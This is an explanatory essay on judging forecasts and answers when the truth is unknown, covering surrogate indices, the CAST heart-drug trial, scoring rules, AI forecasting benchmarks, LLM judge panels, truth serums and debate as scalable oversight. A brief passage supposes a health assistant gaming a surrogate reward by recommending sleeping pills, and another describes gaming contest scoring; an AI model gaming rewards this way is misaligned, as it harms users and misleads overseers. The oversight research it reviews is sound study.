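Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters of results. They used records from three other sites to learn how early employment related to later employment. The prediction came close to the actual long-term effect on employment. Its standard error was 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the index leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later lives.

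Many business experiments last only a week or two, so businesses also have to estimate long-term effects from early results. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, found that the simplest method in use is to multiply the short-run effect on a measure by a conversion factor. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) suggests that the weighting of early measures matters. After the first month, a surrogate index, which combines early measures to predict a later outcome, gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target by maximising early revenue directly did not produce detectably better results than the company's existing practice.

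The hardest assumption to defend is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. The data can't test this, because nobody in either dataset has both a known treatment and a known long-term outcome. For example, smaller classes might raise earnings by improving children's behaviour, which test scores don't fully measure. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. This is sensible, but researchers can add to the library only after the real outcomes arrive. A new training programme could also work differently from the old ones. If it pushed people quickly into dead-end jobs, an index based on early employment would overstate its long-term benefit.

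Surrogates can mislead even if the treatment works entirely through them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, keen customers of a video service watch more and stay subscribed longer. If the service starts playing the next episode automatically, people may watch more without becoming keener, and the index will overestimate how long they will stay subscribed. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the short-term measure improves while the long-term outcome gets worse.

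### The heart-rhythm drugs

The surrogate paradox happened in cardiology. After hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, doctors noticed that many heart attack survivors had extra heartbeats. They thought these beats might lead to fatal rhythms, so they gave drugs to suppress them. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors did this for two decades without empirical evidence that it helped.

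The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack saved lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 heart-attack survivors received encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress these beats well, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely.

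Extra beats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart, and quieting them doesn't repair the damage. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms, so they affected survival in a way that a count of extra beats didn't capture. Among patients with equally quiet recordings, taking the drug still made a large difference to survival, so the count fails Prentice's test.

A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate can hide deaths. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 9 of the 48 patients who received lorcainide had died by the sixth week, compared with 1 of the 47 on a placebo. Among patients whose hearts the researchers could still record, severe rhythm problems occurred in 2 of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against abnormal rhythms, but noted that they hadn't designed the trial to study survival.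 The surrogate left out the patients who had fared worst, because the researchers couldn't record the hearts of those who had died.

The flecainide review argues that doctors then made the opposite mistake when they stopped using the drug for many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence that it was harmful there. CAST had studied people who had survived heart attacks. Accurate long-term results can also mislead people who apply them to patients unlike those in the trial.

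Such failures are more likely when developers train a model on a surrogate, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If the only reward for Silver and Sutton's health assistant were how long users slept this month, it might learn to recommend sleeping pills. The surrogate index for job training came from programmes that nobody had designed to raise the index. Once a system chooses actions to raise the index, the old relationship between the index and the outcome may no longer hold.

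### Why an honest forecast pays

Forecasters state a probability in advance, wait for the outcome, and then score the probability against it. The usual measure is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the true chance of a strike is 60 per cent. A forecaster who says 0.6 scores 0.16 if workers strike and 0.36 if they don't, which averages $0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24$. If she says 0.8 to sound more decisive, she averages $0.6\times0.04+0.4\times0.64=0.28$. In general, if the true chance is $q$, the average score is

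$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the event itself, which nobody can avoid. The second is the penalty for stating something other than $q$, and it is zero only when $p=q$. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward honest forecasts. If the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, a forecaster who thought an event had a 60 per cent chance would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.6 but only 0.40 for claiming certainty by saying 1. Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50 per cent also fails, because it gives 51 per cent and 99 per cent the same credit. Under a Brier reward, unlike right-or-wrong grading, a model that is 20 per cent sure of an answer scores best by saying so.

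The rule rewards honesty only on average. In the strike example, the exaggerator scores better than the honest forecaster whenever workers strike, which is 60 per cent of the time. After fifty such questions with independent outcomes, the exaggerator will still be ahead about one time in twenty. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a moderately noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24 per cent of 50-question tournaments.

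Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that prizes for first place make honesty less attractive. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. His average is twice as bad, but he comes first half the time. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

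An average Brier score also gives little weight to skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better, lower score of about 0.10. A government worried about earthquakes might still prefer the first forecaster.

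### Practising on the past

A system can learn without the wait by forecasting past events, because millions of questions about them already have answers. People can't use these questions very well, since they can't forget who won the last election. But developers can take a model whose training data end at some date, give it documents from that time, and ask it what happened next. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they can wipe the model's memory and run the same questions again with different instructions.

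According to *FutureWorld* (2026), Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on more than 110,000 resolved events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, so if an event happened, a forecast of 0.7 earned −0.09 and a forecast of 0.4 earned −0.36. The model never saw a true probability, but over enough questions honest forecasts earn the most. Its accuracy improved substantially, but it worked from a fixed packet of information about each question, so the training couldn't teach it what to look up.

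*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses news articles to create open-ended questions. Such a question might ask who the next finance minister will be, rather than whether a particular minister will resign. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right name, so a correct answer to an open-ended question is less likely to be luck. But someone has to decide whether "the former mayor" counts as the same answer as her name.

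Testing or training a forecaster on past events is called backtesting, and it works only if the forecaster has no information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026. If researchers use the question in 2025 because it already has an answer, a model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is no. In one dataset, at least 3.8 per cent of the questions revealed their answers because they had resolved early, and in another at least 10 per cent were trivial for similar reasons.

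Questions written from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a named block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer more than 80 per cent of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

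Search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages about Wuhan from before December 2018 and got prominent results about its virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. The pages may have had the right dates, but later events seem to have affected their ranking. Other pages had the wrong dates, such as one labeled January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize from that October.

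A model may also contain information from after the cutoff date its developers state. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the November 15 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. In October, newspapers had discussed a possible meeting, so the model could have guessed. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff and using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. They admit they have no proof that leakage inflated the published scores, though it makes those scores hard to trust.

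Training can also leak answers from one question to another. If a model learns from one question who won an election, it can infer who won the earlier primaries, and it will then be rewarded for remembering instead of forecasting. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model always knows what happened up to the day before and practices only short-range forecasting.

FutureWorld avoids these leaks by training a model on live questions. The model searches for information, makes a forecast and gets its reward when the event occurs. Training therefore has to wait for each outcome, so the method suits questions that resolve in days much better than questions that resolve in years.

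### How good are AI forecasters now?

The most convincing tests also use events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about such events and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) ranked the superforecasters above every model. By July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters.

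The best of these came from the company Cassi AI, which combines several models and a search for recent news. Its $p$-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41 per cent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had $p$-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which are too high to show that the humans are better but are fairly weak evidence that the two are equal. Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public. Epoch AI explains that an uninformed guess scores 50 on this scale and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

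The humans and the machines didn't answer the same questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of each set. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that the superforecasters also had too many questions and too little time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also says the comparison grows less reliable every year. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

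Some of the systems' apparent skill may come from copying betting odds, since about half of a system's overall score comes from questions that people are also betting on, and a system that finds the odds can copy them. *The copier line* adds that the superforecasters' score on these questions is based on only 57 of them. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading systems on 400 past questions with a baseline that used no language model, only the crowd's estimate or a historical average. Only the researchers' own method beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and even that result needs some caution because it came from a backtest.

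In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and machines answer the same questions. Hindustan Times reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. This is strong evidence that AI systems can compete with keen human forecasters, but a single win doesn't show that the winner is better than all of them, because finishing first among several hundred entrants takes luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

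Metaculus also directly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals in the spring round faced the bots that had finished in the top ten. Choosing the team by its results probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

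Together, the tests show that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They can't show how well anyone forecasts ten years ahead. People forecast less accurately the further ahead they look, though skilled forecasters can look further ahead with the same accuracy. A study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

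Making decisions also requires forecasts of what would happen under different choices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. These questions are hard to use for training, because a forecast that more pupils will graduate if a town cuts its class sizes can't be scored if the town never cuts them. Even if the town does and more pupils graduate, the forecast may have been right for the wrong reason, since towns that can afford more teachers tend to have other advantages, and their pupils might have graduated anyway.

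## How can answers be judged when nobody holds the correct one?

Some questions, like the one about class sizes, may never get an answer, and others get one too late to be useful. People still have to decide whether to trust a language model's answers to them. They can check those answers against one another, ask other models, or listen to someone argue that the model is wrong.

### Contradictions

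Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance that a new bridge will open by 2040 and, when asked separately, a 70 per cent chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100 per cent but come to 120, so at least one of them is off by 10 points or more. Anyone can see this without waiting until 2040 or knowing anything about bridges.

A bookmaker could make money from the mistake. At those probabilities, a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge opens is worth 50p to the model, and one that pays £1 if it doesn't is worth 70p. The bookmaker could sell the model both tickets for £1.20 and pay out only £1, whether or not the bridge opened.

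We can also improve the pair of forecasts without knowing the outcome. If the two probabilities add up to $1+d$, subtracting $d/2$ from each lowers their average Brier score by $d^2/4$ whatever happens. Here $d$ is 0.2, so changing the forecasts from 50 and 70 per cent to 40 and 60 improves their average score by 0.01. But only the average is guaranteed to improve. The contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which forecast to change, and if the bridge does open, 40 per cent will have been a worse forecast of that than 50.

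Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten checks of this kind and measured violations partly by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. One check concerns conditional probabilities. The chance that a party wins an election, multiplied by the chance that it would raise taxes if it won, should equal the chance that it wins and raises taxes.

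They then compared forecasters' violations with their accuracy on questions that had since resolved. Forecasters with smaller violations on the conditional check were more accurate, and the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the questions from forecasting sites but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with smaller violations were, if anything, less accurate.

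Those forecasters used models from 2024, and there weren't many of them. Some of the correlation must also come from stronger models being better in general, though errors on a test of academic knowledge correlated less strongly with forecasting accuracy (0.55 and 0.38).

A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. If it answers 50 per cent to every question, it never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

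Newer forecasting models still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a news search and asked it each question separately. The squared error on events and their opposites averaged 0.047, which suggests that the two probabilities typically added up to around 20 points more or less than 100 per cent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had found that most models' logical consistency was already reliable. Perhaps a model can identify two outcomes as mutually exclusive but still fail to apply this when asked about each one separately.

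One remedy that Yuan's team tried, a language model not trained for the task, removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0 per cent worse. For their own method, they trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the score by 9.3 per cent and removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 per cent. The training also used the outcomes of past questions, so the second model had external feedback on which revisions helped.

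*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing a model for incoherence, which doesn't require knowing the true answers. This could make the model's forecasts more consistent, but it faces the isolation objection to coherentism, that beliefs can fit together and still be false. Suppose the forecasts rest on the false assumption that the bridge's builders always finish early. The model will assign too high a probability to the bridge opening by 2040, a slightly higher one to its opening by 2041, and a correspondingly low one to its never opening. These forecasts are consistent, so a coherence check can't detect the mistake.

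### Nine judges, about two votes

Another model might not share that belief about the builders, so people often ask several models and count the votes. Suppose nine judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 68 per cent of the time. The majority will be right about 87 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but no more often than a single judge if they all make the same mistakes.

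*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the panel's majority should have been right about 94 per cent of the time, partly because the wrong votes would have split between two labels. The majority was actually right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

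The number of independent judges that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same questions. In Kohli's panel it was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.18$ independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6.

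Kohli estimated that question difficulty, which might lead judges to make the same mistakes, explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall in this test. Some of the sentences are also ambiguous, so a judge's "mistake" may just be a minority reading. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the nine judges were worth 1.99 on a different test with more definite labels, where they chose the better of two responses.

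Using judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, except for one unstable method that closed more of it on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another.

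The panel was still useful for finding doubtful cases. When all nine judges agreed, the panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when at least one dissented. But 9.1 per cent of its unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas independent judges of the same quality would be wrong in only about 0.02 per cent of theirs. If the models all learned the same misconception, their agreement does not reveal it.

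*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar results for ten models with openly available parameters. Together, they were worth 3.51 independent judges on one dataset, 3.36 on another and 2.89 on a third. If a researcher has ten such judges compare 100 pairs of answers and treats the results as 1,000 independent observations, her true margin of error will be about 1.7 times the one she reports.

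Adding more judges doesn't always solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that even when every judge on a panel is better than chance, treating their shared errors as independent agreement can make the combined verdict wrong on a fixed share of questions, however large the panel.

Agreement with a known answer can also be misleading. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a judge matches the reference verdict, because that figure does not correct for chance agreement. If 90 per cent of the answers in a test are good, a judge that approves everything will match the reference 90 per cent of the time.

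### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

Rewarding judges for agreeing gives them a reason to say what they expect the others to say. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring method that removes this incentive. Each person answers a question, such as whether they enjoyed a play, and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Everyone who gives a particular answer then gets the same information score:

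$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{share that people predicted}}\right)$$

If 30 per cent of people give an answer that people expected 20 per cent to give, each of them scores $\ln(0.3/0.2)\approx0.41$. The other 70 per cent gave an answer that people expected from 80 per cent, so each of them scores $\ln(0.7/0.8)\approx-0.13$. A separate score rewards people for accurately predicting these percentages.

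Honest answers have higher expected scores because a person's own reaction is evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a play is equally likely to be a hit, which 60 per cent of the audience enjoy, or a flop, which only 20 per cent enjoy. Someone who enjoyed it should think it is probably a hit and expect half the audience to have enjoyed it. Someone who disliked it should expect only a third to have enjoyed it. Each therefore expects other people to underestimate how common his or her reaction is. If everyone else answers honestly, a person who enjoyed the play has an expected score of about $+0.11$ for saying so and $-0.19$ for denying it. A person who disliked it has an expected score of about $+0.05$ for admitting it and $-0.28$ for claiming to have enjoyed it.

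The calculation assumes a large audience who start with the same beliefs about the play and expect one another to be honest. *Collective Revelation* adds the assumption that people's opinions come from independent random events whose odds are common knowledge. In a real audience, people start with different beliefs because they have read different reviews, and their opinions aren't independent because they can hear one another laughing. Researchers have since proposed many variations. Lehmann (2024) reviewed them and suggests that simple ones may be easier to test and use.

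Prelec's method rewards honesty rather than correctness, but it can sometimes identify a right answer that most people reject. Suppose 70 per cent of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they expect 90 per cent to agree with them. The 30 per cent who say Canberra know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70 per cent to say Sydney. On average, people predict that 16 per cent will say Canberra. The actual share is 30 per cent, and the method favours Canberra because it is more common than predicted. This works only because some people know the answer and also know that others don't. If everyone thought the capital was Sydney, nobody would say Canberra, and the method couldn't identify it as the right answer.

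Prelec's method is a form of peer prediction, which scores people's answers by comparing them with other people's answers or predictions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to three Llama models, with a small Mistral model as the expert. Across 85 subjects, larger models received higher scores on average, and scores tended to rise with accuracy. This is encouraging because the expert was smaller than any of the models it helped to score. But the researchers could confirm the link with accuracy only where they had the correct answers.

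The independence assumption also fits language models poorly, as Kohli's panel showed, so a method that rewards answers for helping to predict each other may reward a shared mistake.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Unlike these methods, debate is meant to help a judge understand the question. Two copies of a capable model argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Its supporters hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

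Researchers test such methods by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people. Non-experts supervise the model on questions that experts can answer, and the experts only evaluate the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between non-expert and expert supervision. In an early test from 2022, people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that result and adds that other researchers found the benefits depend heavily on the task.

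Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, saw copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate which was true, and chose again. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

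The table shows accuracy before and after. The researchers adjusted the $p$-values for the number of tests. The language models in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Method | Before | After | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
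| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but they had started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which is too small for a final score of 57.6 per cent to be clearly better than guessing. Combining judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made almost no difference.

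Most of the language models already knew most of the answers, so they weren't really judging without knowing which answer was correct. When Carro's team instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about each topic, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro's review, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but when everyone had the same information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests part of the benefit came from passing evidence to the judge.

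In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate where the judge could see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's performance was measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, and had no clear effect in the other two.

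Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The judges that benefited accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single round of criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, so a developer could skip the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers check whether a critic beats the judge before relying on it. This is sensible, but the check requires problems with known answers, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

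### From hard questions to unanswered ones

A question that only an aviation expert can answer looks to a novice much like one that nobody can answer. If debate helps the novice with the first kind of question, that is some reason to expect it to help with the second.

But when nobody knows the answer, both debaters may be wrong. In Carro's experiment, one of the two statements was always true, and the model defending it could draw on what people already knew. Two eighteenth-century doctors might have debated whether to take ten ounces of blood from a feverish patient or twenty. A judge could have chosen the better argument every time and never heard either doctor suggest taking none. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share a mistake, in which case neither will point it out.

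Success in these tests is therefore evidence that debate can bring out what the debaters know, but not that they are right. Elasky's team treats even the step from programming to subjects without automatic checks as an untested hypothesis. Questions that nobody can answer yet would make a better test. Judges could watch debates about experiments that are still running, record their verdicts, and compare them with the results when they arrive.

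People who can't answer a question can sometimes rule out a wrong answer. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such weak signals from specialists to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four possible answers and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. They will then rule out a model's wrong answer about a third of the time, so if they rule out 10 per cent of its answers, about 30 per cent are wrong. This gives a fair estimate without an answer key, as long as the specialists are right about what they rule out and are as likely to rule out the wrong answers the model prefers as any others.

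### Two research papers and their reviewers

Research often has no answer key, and few people understand a new question well enough to judge an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called shadow evaluation, which uses judges who already know the question well. The team gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's work.

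One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software fault. But the researchers scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas the researchers found reasonable, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

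The agent working on tables tried six measures, found none useful, and concluded that the model's internal workings held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a huge leap. He could say so without knowing the right answer, because a seventh measure might have worked. But somebody would have to find a useful signal to show that the agent's conclusion was false. An expert who doesn't know the answer can still establish that the evidence for a claim is too weak, or that somebody has made the claim before.

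Expert reviewers can also be biased. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on another approach to the same question. They never reviewed a rival human team's attempt, so we can't tell how harshly they would have judged one. The main team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement in AI is imminent. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents would fail.

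These problems probably don't explain the low scores. The reviewers pointed to specific faults, and Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same faults when they gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software. They also released the reviews and much of the agents' work, so other experts can check part of the evidence.

Blind peer review would have hidden the AI's involvement, but its verdicts are unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and reporting only the acceptances. If each poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, submitting twenty gives an 88 per cent chance that at least one is accepted.

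The agents also had a built-in AI reviewer assess their drafts. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is weak evidence that AI can already judge research better than it can do it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Testing whether this reviewer can recognise good research would require giving it good papers, and people would first have to agree on which papers those were.
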